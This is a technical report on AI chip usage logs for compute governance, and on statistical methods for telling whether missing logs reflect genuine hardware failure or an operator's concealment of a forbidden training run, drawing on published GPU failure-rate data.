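# Telling hardware failure from concealment when AI chip usage logs go missing

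## What AI chip usage logs are and how they go missing

An AI chip usage log is a tamper-evident record of the work a chip has done. Researchers in AI governance have proposed such logs so that a regulator or a rival state could check whether anyone has trained an AI model in breach of agreed rules. The proposals cover in detail how to write and read the logs, but they include much less on what to conclude when a log is missing. A log can be lost when a chip fails in use, its owner scraps it, or the building that houses it burns. Someone hiding a forbidden training run can give the same explanations for a missing log.

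In this report, the *operator* is the company or state that runs the chips and must account for their logs. The *verifier* is the regulator, inspectorate or foreign government that checks those logs. A log that disappears through failure, accident or ordinary disposal is a *benign loss*. *Concealment* means destroying, withholding or misreporting a chip or its log to hide what the chip did.

### Why one chip's log can expose a whole training run

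An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the huge matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's computation. Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPUs are examples. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) distinguishes them from gaming cards by the speed of the links between chips. Those links matter because a large model does not fit in one chip's memory. Engineers split its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, into shards and put one on each chip. At every step the chips work through a batch of data, exchange their results and update their shards together. A large training run keeps thousands of chips in step for weeks or months.

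At any moment, each chip in the run holds an up-to-date piece, or shard, of the model, so a record from any one chip is evidence about the whole run. Shavit's logging scheme relies on this. At random moments, the chip's firmware (the low-level software inside the device) briefly freezes the chip and copies the shard in memory to the host, the ordinary server processor that drives the chip. The operator stores the copy. The firmware also computes a hash of the shard, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. The same shard always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different shard to match it. The firmware then either writes the hash to memory on the chip that only the firmware can alter, or signs the hash with the chip's private key and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.

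Later the verifier reads the hash and asks the operator for the matching shard and a transcript of the training run: the data, the settings and the intermediate versions of the model. The operator must show that training according to the transcript would have produced that shard. How to show this was an open problem when Shavit wrote, because researchers had already defeated the existing methods of checking transcripts. Snapshots must be taken at random times, because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. They must also be rare, because the other chips in the run may have to wait while one is frozen. Shavit's calculations assume an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days.

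The verifier does not need to read every chip. It draws some at random from a directory of who owns which chips, checks their serial numbers, reads their hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Suppose that a forbidden run occupies a share $r$ of the operator's fleet, and that chips log $f$ snapshots a day. A chip in the run has logged at least one snapshot in the past $t$ days with probability $1-e^{-ft}$, so a random draw exposes the run with probability

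$$q = r\,(1-e^{-ft}).$$

The probability that all $n$ draws miss the run is $(1-q)^n$. For example, exceeding the permitted amount by 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations keeps about 4,030 H100s busy for a year. In a fleet of 100,000, the share $r$ is about 4%. A 30-day window makes the second factor in $q$ 95%, so $q$ is 3.8%. A 90% chance of detection then takes 59 draws over the year. Shavit's table gives 60, or five chips a month.

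That number is very small, but it assumes the verifier can read every chip it draws. If the operator can claim that a drawn chip has failed, and the verifier then draws another, the verifier will never detect a run whose 4,030 chips are all reported as failed. Whether so many reported failures would stand out depends on how often chips normally fail, which the next section covers.

Destroying a chip, for example by shredding it, removes evidence of tampering as well as the usage log. Shavit concedes that an attacker with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's built-in protections, but relies on most such attacks leaving physical damage that an inspector can find.

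### Where the log sits

Shavit's design allows for storage on the chip, on the host or on a remote server, and different accidents threaten each.

| Place | What destroys the log | What the log survives |
|---|---|---|
| On the chip | Fatal damage to the chip's memory; fire; loss or scrapping of the board | A dead host; a network failure |
| On the host | Disk failure; a reinstalled system; fire or flood in the hall; scrapping of the server; plain deletion | Death or replacement of the chip |
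| On a remote server | Failure or attack at the server; a broken link before the record arrives | Anything that happens in the data centre afterwards |

Shavit keeps the option of on-chip storage open because it suits a secure data centre with no connection to the outside world. But if the chip is lost or destroyed, the log stored on it is lost too. A remote server avoids this problem. Shavit adds a rule that the server must acknowledge each hash before the chip may resume work. This helps with missing logs because a chip with intact firmware will stop at its next snapshot if its network cable is severed. The drawback is that an outage at the verifier's server could also halt the operator's training run, and operators would probably object.

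Whichever option the parties choose, the host has to store the shards, because they are too large to keep on the chip. If the host's disk fails but a shard's hash survives elsewhere, the verifier has a genuine hash and no shard to compare it to. The verifier then knows that the chip held something in memory at a certain time but cannot find out what it was.

### Four situations behind an absent log

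To a verifier watching from a remote server, silence is silence. It can have four quite different causes.

The chip may be dead, meaning it no longer starts. An inspector can still examine the chip and its serial number, and a laboratory may be able to recover its memory.

The chip may also be gone because it was sold, stolen, shredded, returned to the manufacturer, or burned beyond recognition. The only evidence left is then paperwork, and a chip that the operator reports as scrapped may be running in another building. This explanation is the easiest to invent and the hardest to check, and checking it depends heavily on registries that track each chip to the end of its life.

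A chip may also be idle or disconnected, like a spare in a storeroom or a chip in a machine waiting for electricity. A technician can switch it on, and its log should read correctly and show no work. The suspicion is that the chip ran with its logging disabled.

Finally, the chip may work normally while its log has a gap. A firmware bug or corrupted memory could cause the gap. Shavit also describes a trick in which the operator installs the logging firmware only shortly before an inspection, so the record begins late.

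Gaps in the logs are hard to recognise. If a chip takes snapshots at random times, averaging one every ten days, it has a 37% chance of logging nothing in ten days and a 5% chance of logging nothing in thirty, even if it never stops working. Among 10,000 such chips, about 500 would show an empty month without any tampering. Serial numbers on the snapshots would reveal a deletion, and signed messages sent at fixed intervals would show when a chip was off. Random snapshots alone do neither. Some chips will also have no logs at all. AI chips are used for other scientific computing too, and Shavit accepts that some must be exempt from logging until someone finds a reliable way to tell training from other work.

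These cases differ from an operator's refusal to cooperate, which Shavit treats as a sign of guilt, as an auditor would. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes the same view, citing practice in nuclear non-proliferation, and adds that an agreement could make non-cooperation itself a violation. But an operator who hands over a dead chip appears to have cooperated.

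Shavit addresses this problem only in footnote 22, a single sentence. If an operator loses a large number of chips, or the chips are destroyed beyond recognition, the verifier or a consortium of governments may investigate whether the operator "is lying to evade oversight". The footnote gives no figure for "large", no list of what investigators should examine and no rule for an inconclusive investigation. It also doesn't cover slow attrition, in which chips drop out a few at a time and no single event seems worth investigating. Shavit assumes an operator who will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant, and such an operator would choose slow attrition because the losses would look like everyone else's.

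### What exists in late 2026

No law or treaty in force requires AI chips to keep usage logs of this kind, and the technology to meet such a requirement is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms in April as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". It rated both on-chip metering, which counts the operations a chip performs, and proof-of-training schemes like Shavit's as "requires R&D", meaning plausible on paper but without a working prototype. The paper adopts an earlier estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and a further 4 years for the new chips to spread. Counting from April 2026, the chips would be widespread in late 2031 at the earliest.

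The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power use. However, Nvidia designed them for debugging and they are accessible through firmware interfaces, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against a hostile operator. Baker and colleagues expect on-chip features to offer the clearest view of what a chip did, but also warn of unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges. Even so, of the eight proposed agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), four include on-chip verification and five include reporting of compute use.

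Some researchers are trying to avoid relying on the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the current into an Nvidia H200 can reveal training hidden inside work that the operator declared as serving a finished model. A current sensor is a separate device, so its record could survive if the chip fails. The measurements come from a laboratory setup that is very different from a monitored data centre.

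Existing law mostly requires less. According to Ansari, the EU, the US and the UK have relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, without an independent technical check. The latest American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It uses export licences, reporting, and a duty on data centres and exporters to investigate their customers. The nearest existing duty to keep a log covers inventory, which shows that a chip is present but not what it computed. As *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) explains, overseas data centres with a special trusted status under US export rules must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the general record-keeping rules do not cover such logs.

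In early December, congressional leaders were attaching the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. More relevant to usage logs, the department would also have a year to study further measures, including tamper prevention and workload verification, and could then make some of them compulsory, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *Chip Security Act*. Even location tracking has met resistance. The American semiconductor industry's trade association called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but one of the bill's sponsors has said that Nvidia privately told him it could be done, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking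 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest product on the market. It began as a free service for monitoring the health and integrity of large fleets, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia made it compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the US, which are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and signal delays to judge whether they are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It does not provide a tamper-evident record of what a chip computed, but a history of the chip's health, held by someone other than the operator, would be useful evidence when the operator later says that the chip failed.

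### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier facing a missing log can err by accusing an honest operator or by excusing a dishonest one. A false accusation between states could wreck the agreement the logs were meant to support. A false excuse lets a forbidden model go undetected and shows other operators how to do the same. Demanding stronger proof before an accusation makes false accusations rarer but false excuses more common. To reduce both errors, the verifier needs evidence whose likelihood depends on whether the operator is honest.

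The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if someone concealed the logs, divided by its probability if the loss was benign. The odds of concealment after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier oversees 100 operators and one of them is concealing a training run. An operator reports that a power fault has ruined a whole rack of chips, including the logs. If 2% of honest operators have such a loss in a year and 60% of concealing operators would stage one, the likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.02 = 30. The prior odds of concealment were 1 to 99, so they are now 30 to 99, a probability of about 23%. A verifier that accused every operator with such a loss would accuse about two honest ones a year and still have a 40% chance of missing the concealing one. If a whistleblower had already raised the odds to 1 to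 9, the same report would raise the probability to about 77%.

Further evidence multiplies the odds in the same way. If work schedules showed that the rack had been busy with an undeclared job, and that finding had a likelihood ratio of 10, the original odds would rise to 300 to 99, or a probability of about 75%. Multiplying is valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. Fifty logs lost in one fire count as one piece of evidence, because the fire would destroy all fifty whether or not the operator was honest.

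## How often AI chips fail and how often the log is lost with them

To judge a report of 4,030 dead chips in a fleet of 100,000, the verifier needs to know how many would be expected to fail without any concealment. That expected number, together with its uncertainty, is the *baseline*. Operators and researchers have published plenty about failing AI chips, but they mostly measure how often training runs stop, which engineers care about because thousands of idle chips cost money. The verifier needs to know how often a chip fails and its log is lost too, which is much rarer.

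The path from the common event to the rare one is a funnel with four levels:

1. *Interruption*: a job stops unexpectedly. The cause can be anything from a software bug to a dead chip.
2. *Fault needing a reset*: a chip stops working properly until someone resets it or reboots its server.
3. *Permanent failure*: no reset or reboot clears the fault, so the operator must replace the chip or its board.
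4. *Unreadable log*: a chip has failed permanently and nobody can read the log stored on it.

AI chips can log thousands of serious errors for every chip that is replaced. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) studied Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of AI chip that Nvidia makes.) Over 895 days, Delta's 448 A100s, the generation before the H100, logged 14,821 serious errors, and engineers replaced four of the chips.

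### Interruptions to large training runs

The best-known figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, a language model it released in 2024. As Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recounts, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. Meta blamed 148 of them on faulty GPUs and another 72 on the high-bandwidth memory packaged with each GPU. To turn these counts into an annual rate, multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, then divide the faults by the result:

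$$16{,}384 \times \frac{54}{365} \approx 2{,}424 \text{ chip-years}, \qquad \frac{148+72}{2{,}424} \approx 9.1\% \text{ a year}.$$

This is an upper bound on permanent failure in that run, because the chips work in step and a fault in one stops the job even if that chip works perfectly after a reset. Meta also listed 48 interruptions under four smaller GPU headings. One heading was silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong answers without raising an error. Including all 48 raises the upper bound to 11%.

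The counts in Meta's table are a better basis for repeating this calculation than the percentages. The table lists faulty GPUs as 30.1% of interruptions, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The counts add up to 419 while the percentages add up to only 94.9%, so the misprint must be in the percentage. Meta's often-repeated statement that GPU problems caused 58.7% of the interruptions contains the same mistake, and the correct figure based on the counts is 64%.

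More recent figures from Meta are lower. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that averaged 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight chips to a server, the usual number, the Llama 3 run had 3.8. The table of causes for the newer job covers 678 interruptions and gives no dates, though at the quoted rate they would have taken about 74 days to accumulate. The daily rate is enough for the conversion:

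$$2.3 \times \frac{365}{1{,}000 \times 8} \approx 0.105,$$

or 10.5 interruptions per 100 chips a year. High-bandwidth memory caused 155 of the 678 and faulty GPU computation another 50. Together they make up 30% of the total, or 3.2% a year, about a third of the equivalent figure for Llama 3. The true share could be higher. Another 122 interruptions came from devices on the server's internal bus, a heading that covers both GPUs and disks. Counting all of those, and every other fault that might have been in a GPU, gives 5.8%.

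Salpekar and colleagues attribute the drop from 9.1% to 3.2% to fixes for particular faults and to the "aggressive isolation" of misbehaving GPUs. If engineers pull a chip before it can stop the job, it is not counted, even if it turns out to be dead. The drop therefore doesn't prove that chips now die less often, and 3.2% is a less reliable upper limit for the whole fleet than it appears.

The rate also does not scale neatly. The same paper puts the interval between failures on 100,000 GPUs at 18 minutes, but at 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day it would be about 50 minutes. Lablup cites another estimate of roughly 30 minutes, which happens to match the Llama 3 rate. A verifier that used one job's failure rate to judge another could be wrong by a factor of nearly three, even if no one were concealing anything.

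### Faults that a reset clears

Lablup, whose software manages GPU clusters, also published its own data from a cluster of 63 servers holding 504 B200s, the generation after the H100. A group of companies used the cluster to train a language model in late 2025. It had 17 failures over 55 days. For ten of them, Nvidia's driver recorded an XID code, a number that identifies a fault. Each code has a standard remedy.

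| Fault | XID code | Failures | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the links between chips | 145, 149 | 5 | Reset the chip |
| Chip dropped off the server's bus | 79 | 2 | Reboot the server |
| Chip's control processor stopped responding | 119 | 1 | Reset the chip |
| Memory error, contained | 94 | 2 | Restart the job |
| Server unreachable | None | 2 | None listed |
| Other, such as slow running | None | 5 | None listed |

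Eight of the 17 therefore called for a reset or reboot, and none of the listed remedies is to replace the chip. But these are first responses. A chip that drops off the bus once may do it again, and engineers may eventually stop using it.

XID codes also miss many failures. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analysed 11 months of data from two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s between them. When a bus failure made a GPU inaccessible, the matching XID code was missing 57% of the time on the larger cluster and 37% on the smaller. On Delta, 36 servers locked up in a way that could stop the driver from recording any error. An operator may therefore be unable to produce a fault code for a dead chip even if it is hiding nothing.

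Nvidia built its chips to survive some memory faults. According to Nvidia's *Row Remapping*, every bank of memory has spare rows, and the hardware can swap one in for a degrading row. The swap takes effect at the next reset, and remapping fails if no spare is left. Cui and colleagues counted 24 uncorrectable memory errors on Delta's 608 H100s in 146 days. Remapping handled 16 of them and failed for the other eight. The A100s had 34 such errors over a much longer period, with no remapping failures. Per chip, an uncorrectable memory error occurred about once every ten years on the H100s and once every 32 years on the A100s.

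A remapping failure is the closest thing in these data to an early sign of permanent failure, but the chip can usually stay in use. A reset clears the error, and Delta's engineers replace only the GPUs that keep producing it.

*Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) covers 10,693 A100s on three supercomputers, including Delta, over 67.77 million hours of operation, or about 7,700 chip-years. Because the study is about memory errors, its data don't give a death rate for the chips.

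The best record of GPU failures over whole lifetimes comes from an older machine, Titan, which ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for nearly seven years. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) followed its 18,688 GPUs. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) reanalysed a cleaned version of the data with 19,319 GPUs, counting only the first failure of each. In that version, 1,127 GPUs first failed by losing contact with the host and 3,093 by a double-bit memory error, which the chip can detect but not correct. Together these make up 22% of the GPUs over the machine's life. The word "failure" is misleading here, because many of these chips went back to work and the same position in Titan could fail several times.

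### Chips that engineers replaced

The most useful count of permanent failures comes from Delta. Its engineers replaced four A100s, all of which had stopped booting, and two H100s, which had uncorrectable memory errors and remapping failures. That is 0.4% a year for the A100s (four in 1,099 chip-years) and 0.8% a year for the H100s (two in 243). These rates are very uncertain because the counts are so small. The 95% confidence interval is 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s and 0.1% to 3.0% for the H100s.

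Delta's chips may also have been under less stress than chips in a fleet that trains large models around the clock. The A100s averaged 51% utilisation and the H100s 41%, and liquid cooling kept their mean temperatures at 40°C or below. The count also leaves out chips that engineers replaced during testing, before the machine opened to users.

The table below shows the main datasets on one scale. The Titan rate is a rough figure, calculated by dividing the number of first failures by the 100,000 chip-years that *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* covers.

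| Fleet | Level of the funnel | Events | Per 100 chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s, 54 days | Interruptions, all causes | 419 | 17.3 |
| | Interruptions blamed on a GPU or its memory | 220 | 9.1 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions, all causes | 678 | 10.5 |
| | Interruptions blamed on a GPU or its memory | 205 | 3.2 |
| 504 B200s, 55 days | Failures, all causes | 17 | 22.4 |
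| | Faults needing a reset or reboot | 8 | 10.5 |
| Titan, 19,319 GPUs, nearly 7 years | First fault of each GPU | 4,220 | About 4 |
| Delta, 448 A100s, 895 days | Replaced chips | 4 | 0.4 |
| Delta, 608 H100s, 146 days | Replaced chips | 2 | 0.8 |

### Why fleets differ

A new generation of chips can fail more in some ways and less in others, so a baseline from A100s would mislead a verifier about H100s, both in how many chips fail and in which explanations are plausible. Delta's H100s had more memory trouble than its A100s. Cui and colleagues attribute this mainly to the H100s having 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 40, with the same limit of 512 remapped rows. But the control processor that caused 3,857 errors on the A100s caused three on the H100s, and no H100 dropped off the bus.

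Failure rates also change as chips age. Engineers often describe this with a "bathtub" curve, which is high at first, then low and flat, then high again as parts wear out. During Delta's testing phase, serious errors came every 0.15 hours across the machine. In normal use they came every 1.4 hours, with no clear trend after that. The eight H100 remapping failures also happened early. An honest operator that has just installed a large fleet should therefore lose more chips than one whose fleet is two years old. Wear is harder to see in data from young machines, but the mix of faults on Titan did change with age. In three example GPUs that Min and colleagues modelled, the risk of losing contact with the host, relative to the risk of a memory error, was highest when the GPUs were about two and a half to three and a half years old.

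Titan also shows that a shared defect can lead to more GPU replacements than the average failure rate of a healthy fleet would predict. Its operators had to carry out three rounds of rework, two on the mechanical assembly of the GPUs and one on their circuit boards. The original dataset contains over 30,000 GPUs for a machine with room for 18,688, which suggests that Titan received more than 11,000 replacements over its life. A verifier facing a similar wave of losses would want to know whether other owners of the same chip were seeing it too.

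Heat explains some of the variation in chip failures within a single building. Each of Titan's 200 cabinets held three stacked cages of GPUs, and GPUs in the top cage failed sooner than those in the bottom one. Survival also varied with the cabinet's place in the room. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* attributes the pattern to how well the machine removed heat. If an operator can show that one end of a hall was hot, a cluster of failures there is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

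Problems are often concentrated in a few machines. In the B200 cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, though these exclusions partly reflect caution, and two of the three servers were only slow. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. On Delta, one chip produced about 99% of the tens of thousands of logged "uncontained" memory errors, which are errors the chip fails to confine to the program using the faulty memory. Most of these errors date from the testing phase.

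Clustering of this kind inflates the upper levels of the funnel far more than the lower ones, because a flaky chip can interrupt a job ten times but the operator replaces it only once. This is another reason to treat the Llama 3 figure as a ceiling. Permanent failures can also cluster, because of heat, a bad batch or a faulty power supply, and their number then varies more from year to year than it would if the failures were independent. Any test for too many missing logs has to allow for this extra variation, called *overdispersion*.

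Genuine hardware failures also tend to happen without warning. Control-processor errors on Delta's A100s had no preceding error 99% of the time. Lablup searched 751 measurements for early signs of the ten failures with XID codes and found no single measurement that consistently gave warning. A verifier should therefore not expect readings to worsen before a chip fails.

### Chips that are only offline

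The log of a chip that is down for repair can't be retrieved right away, but it may be retrievable later. Chips go down for repair far more often than they fail permanently. Cui and colleagues estimate that each of Delta's A100 servers was available 99.4% of the time and each of its H100 servers 99.3%, which amounts to nine or ten minutes of downtime a day. They assume that every serious error takes the server down, so actual availability was probably higher.

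Returning a server to use took 0.88 hours on average for A100s and 2.2 hours for H100s. One H100 server was back in use two minutes after a memory error, and another took 19 hours. An A100 server took 23 hours because the engineers first had to let its other jobs finish.

Kokolis and colleagues describe automatic health checks at Meta that run every five minutes. If a check finds a serious failure, such as a GPU that the server cannot reach, the system takes the server out of service at once and restarts its jobs elsewhere. For less serious problems, the system waits until the current job ends before removing the server. The server returns to service when it passes all the checks.

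An offline chip mostly just delays the verifier. It does no work, so no activity is missing from its log. A verifier that draws 60 chips at random over a year, as in Shavit's calculation, should expect to find fewer than one of them offline at the moment of the draw, and can come back the next day. Resets and reboots take hours, so they do not explain why a chip has been "down for repair" for two months. Such a chip may be waiting for a spare part, but the operator should be able to say which part and show the order.

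### A working range for permanent failure

For a fleet past its early months, a reasonable range for permanent failure is 0.4% to 3% of chips a year. The lower end is Delta's replacement rate for A100s. The upper end is the top of the confidence interval for Delta's H100s, which is close to the 3.2% from Meta's 32,000-GPU job. The failure rate of a newly installed fleet, or one with a shared defect like Titan's, could exceed this range without any concealment.

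In a fleet of 100,000 chips, a death rate of 0.4% to 3% a year means 400 to 3,000 dead chips. A verifier that took Llama 3's 9% as the death rate would expect about 9,000. An operator with 1,000 real failures could then also report all 4,030 chips from a hidden run as dead, and the total of 5,030 would still be well below what the verifier expected.

If the host keeps the records, losing one disk could also mean losing the records of all eight chips in the server. Disks caused at least 30 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's newer job, or nearly four per 100 servers a year. However, many of Meta's disk failures came from a firmware bug that made disks read-only, and the files already on those disks may still be recoverable.

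None of these datasets measures how often a failed chip's log is lost. The operators counted errors, interruptions and replacements, but did not report whether data stored on the chips they removed could still be read. Delta's four dead A100s would not boot, so an inspector could not have read their logs in the ordinary way, although a laboratory might have managed it. Its two H100s had faulty working memory, but a chip with that fault might still start and let an inspector read a log held in separate storage. Six chips are too few to estimate the proportion of failed chips that lose their logs. Until someone tests a large batch of failed chips, the rate of permanent failure can serve only as an upper limit on how often a chip's own faults destroy the log stored on it.

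## Testing whether too many logs are missing

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 chips, 1% of them fail permanently each quarter, and one in five of those failures leaves a log that nobody can read. The verifier should expect 200 missing logs a quarter. If the operator reports 260 one quarter, whether that is too many depends on how much an honest operator's count normally varies around 200.

These are round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A failure rate of 1% a quarter is 4% a year, slightly above the range that published data support for an established fleet. The one-in-five share is a guess, since nobody has measured it, and every calculation below depends on it. If the real share were 26%, the verifier should have expected 260 all along.

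### If failures are independent

The simplest assumption is that each of $n$ chips loses its log with the same probability $p$, whatever happens to the others. The number of missing logs, $X$, then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of seeing $x$ or more is

$$P(X \ge x) = \sum_{k=x}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Here $n$ is 100,000 and $p$ is 0.002. The average is $np = 200$, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is $\sqrt{np(1-p)} \approx 14$. A count of 260 is a little over four standard deviations above the average. The exact probability of 260 or more is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 37,000.

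When $p$ is this small, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer and needs only the expected count $\mu$:

$$P(X = k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}.$$

With $\mu = 200$, the probability of 260 or more is 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 36,000. The Poisson form is easier to use for a mixed fleet because the verifier can add up the expected counts for each kind of chip.

To turn this into a rule, the verifier picks a threshold $c$ and raises an alarm when the count reaches it. The *false-alarm rate* is the probability that an operator with only benign losses reaches $c$. The *detection probability* is the chance that an operator who conceals $d$ logs on top of its benign losses $B$ reaches it:

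$$\alpha = P(B \ge c), \qquad D(d) = P(B + d \ge c).$$

A threshold of 246 missing logs keeps the false-alarm rate to no more than 1 in 1,000. An operator who hides 60 logs has an 85% chance of setting off the alarm, and hiding 64 raises that to 90%. If all 4,030 chips from the hidden run in Shavit's example lost their logs in one quarter, the excess would be obvious. The choice of test matters for smaller losses, or for the same losses spread over years.

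### If the failure rate moves

The independence assumption helped convict an innocent nurse, Lucia de Berk. A Dutch court found her guilty of murdering patients in 2003, after an expert calculated a 1 in 342 million chance that an innocent nurse would have been on duty for so many deaths and emergencies. She was acquitted at a retrial in 2010. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, reworked the expert's data. De Berk had worked 201 shifts and been present at 14 incidents, when about three would be expected at the average rate. With the wards pooled and one fixed rate for every nurse, the probability was 1 in 3.8 million. When they let the rate differ between nurses, it was 1 in 49. They assumed a large amount of variation, with a standard deviation equal to the average, rather than measuring it, but even much less variation would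 have made the original figure meaningless.

Chip failures cluster too. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) distinguishes random failures, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, from systematic ones, which have an underlying cause and recur on the same servers. *Failure Data Analysis of HPC Systems* (2013) reports that 501 machines went down on a single day, which would practically never happen if failures were independent.

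If the true rate in each quarter is itself random, following a gamma distribution with average $\mu$ and a relative standard deviation of $v$, the count follows a negative binomial distribution. With $r = 1/v^2$,

$$P(X=k) = \frac{\Gamma(k+r)}{\Gamma(r)\,k!}\left(\frac{r}{r+\mu}\right)^{r}\left(\frac{\mu}{r+\mu}\right)^{k}, \qquad \text{variance} = \mu + v^2\mu^2.$$

(The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends factorials to fractions.) If the rate varies by 30%, the variance is 200 + 3,600 and the standard deviation is 62. A count of 260 is then less than one standard deviation above the mean, and an honest operator would reach that count in 16% of quarters. The table compares three degrees of variation, each with a threshold set to give a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000.

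| Variation in the true rate | Standard deviation of the count | Chance of 260 or more if honest | Threshold | Hidden logs needed for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 0.003% | 246 | 64 |
| 10% | 24 | 1.1% | 284 | 115 |
| 30% | 62 | 16% | 445 | 319 |

With 30% variation, an operator who hides 60 logs has less than a 1% chance of setting off the alarm.

Published data don't establish whether 30% is realistic. At Meta, Kokolis and colleagues found that the larger cluster's 30-day average failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 server-days within a year. A driver bug, a new health check and a handful of servers with bad network links caused much of the variation. A repair or software fix clears most of the failures they counted. The rate of permanent failures may well be steadier, but the published counts of replaced chips are too small to show how steady.

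A larger fleet helps only against some kinds of overdispersion. If logs always vanished eight at a time, a server's worth, the standard deviation would be 40 instead of 14, but it would still shrink relative to the count as the fleet grew. Variation in the rate would not shrink in this way. With ten times as many chips, the operator would expect 2,000 missing logs, and 30% variation would still give a standard deviation of about 600. In *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (2012), Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues found both patterns in English hospital data. They generally recommend the model in which the extra variation persists, because it usually fits better. Official practice in England has moved the same way. The Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI) compares each hospital trust's deaths with the number expected for its patients. Since January 2012,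 its publishers have classed trusts only by limits that allow for overdispersion, according to the Health and Social Care Information Centre's *SHMI specification* (2015).

### Recovering the power of the test

Some of the variation has causes that the verifier can observe, and accounting for them reduces the standard deviation. The first step is to compare chips of the same model, age, manufacturing batch and hall. Suppose 60,000 of the 100,000 chips are well established and lose 0.1% of their logs a quarter, and the other 40,000 are new and lose 0.35%. The expected total is 60 + 140 = 200 missing logs. If the operator then replaces 20,000 old chips with new ones, the expected total becomes 40 + 210 = 250, so a report of 260 is ordinary. A verifier who used the earlier fleet-wide average would still expect 200 and would wrongly accuse the operator of concealment.

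Some causes affect everyone who owns the same chip, and here other operators provide the comparison. Suppose they run 400,000 chips of the same model and age and have lost 800 logs this quarter. Together with the suspect's 260 that makes 1,060. If all the chips shared one rate, however high or low it was this quarter, the suspect's share would be binomial:

$$O_1 \sim \text{Binomial}\!\left(O_1+O_2,\ \frac{E_1}{E_1+E_2}\right),$$

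where $O_1$ and $O_2$ are the observed counts and $E_1$ and $E_2$ the expected ones. Spiegelhalter and colleagues use this test to compare one hospital in two periods, and it works equally well for two fleets. The suspect has a fifth of the chips, so its expected share is 212, and the probability of 260 or more is about 1 in 5,400. Had the other operators lost 1,040, the expected share would have been exactly 260. The test never needs the true failure rate, or the guess that one failure in five destroys the log, provided that both are the same for everyone.

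They won't be quite the same, because one operator's hall is hotter or its power supply is worse. If comparison removes most of the 30% variation but leaves 10% that is specific to each operator, the second row of the table applies. A count of 260 then has a probability of about 1 in 90, which is low enough to justify questions but not an accusation.

A hierarchical model makes these comparisons for all operators at once. It treats each operator's true rate as a draw from a spread of rates, estimates the spread from everyone's data, and pulls each operator's own figure towards the average, more strongly where there is less data. In the gamma model above, the estimate of an operator's rate relative to the average is

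$$\frac{r + O}{r + E}.$$

If the spread between operators is 30%, $r$ is 11.1. A small operator that expected 10 missing logs and lost 16 has a raw excess of 60%, and a large operator that expected 200 and lost 260 has a raw excess of 30%. The model estimates that both are 28% above average. The small operator's raw excess was mostly noise, while the large operator's is real but within the normal spread.

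The same approach can be applied to smaller units, such as halls and racks. Min and colleagues cite lifetime models for the Titan supercomputer's GPUs in which location effects are spatially correlated, so data from one position helps estimate GPU lifetimes at neighbouring positions. This requires rack-level data, which an operator may be reluctant to share.

### When the operator supplies the baseline

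All of this assumes that the expected count is accurate. An operator that supplies its own failure history has an incentive to make its failure rate look high, and it can do so without inventing any failures. For example, it could scrap a thousand worthless old chips during the reference year, which would raise the number of missing logs it is allowed in every later year.

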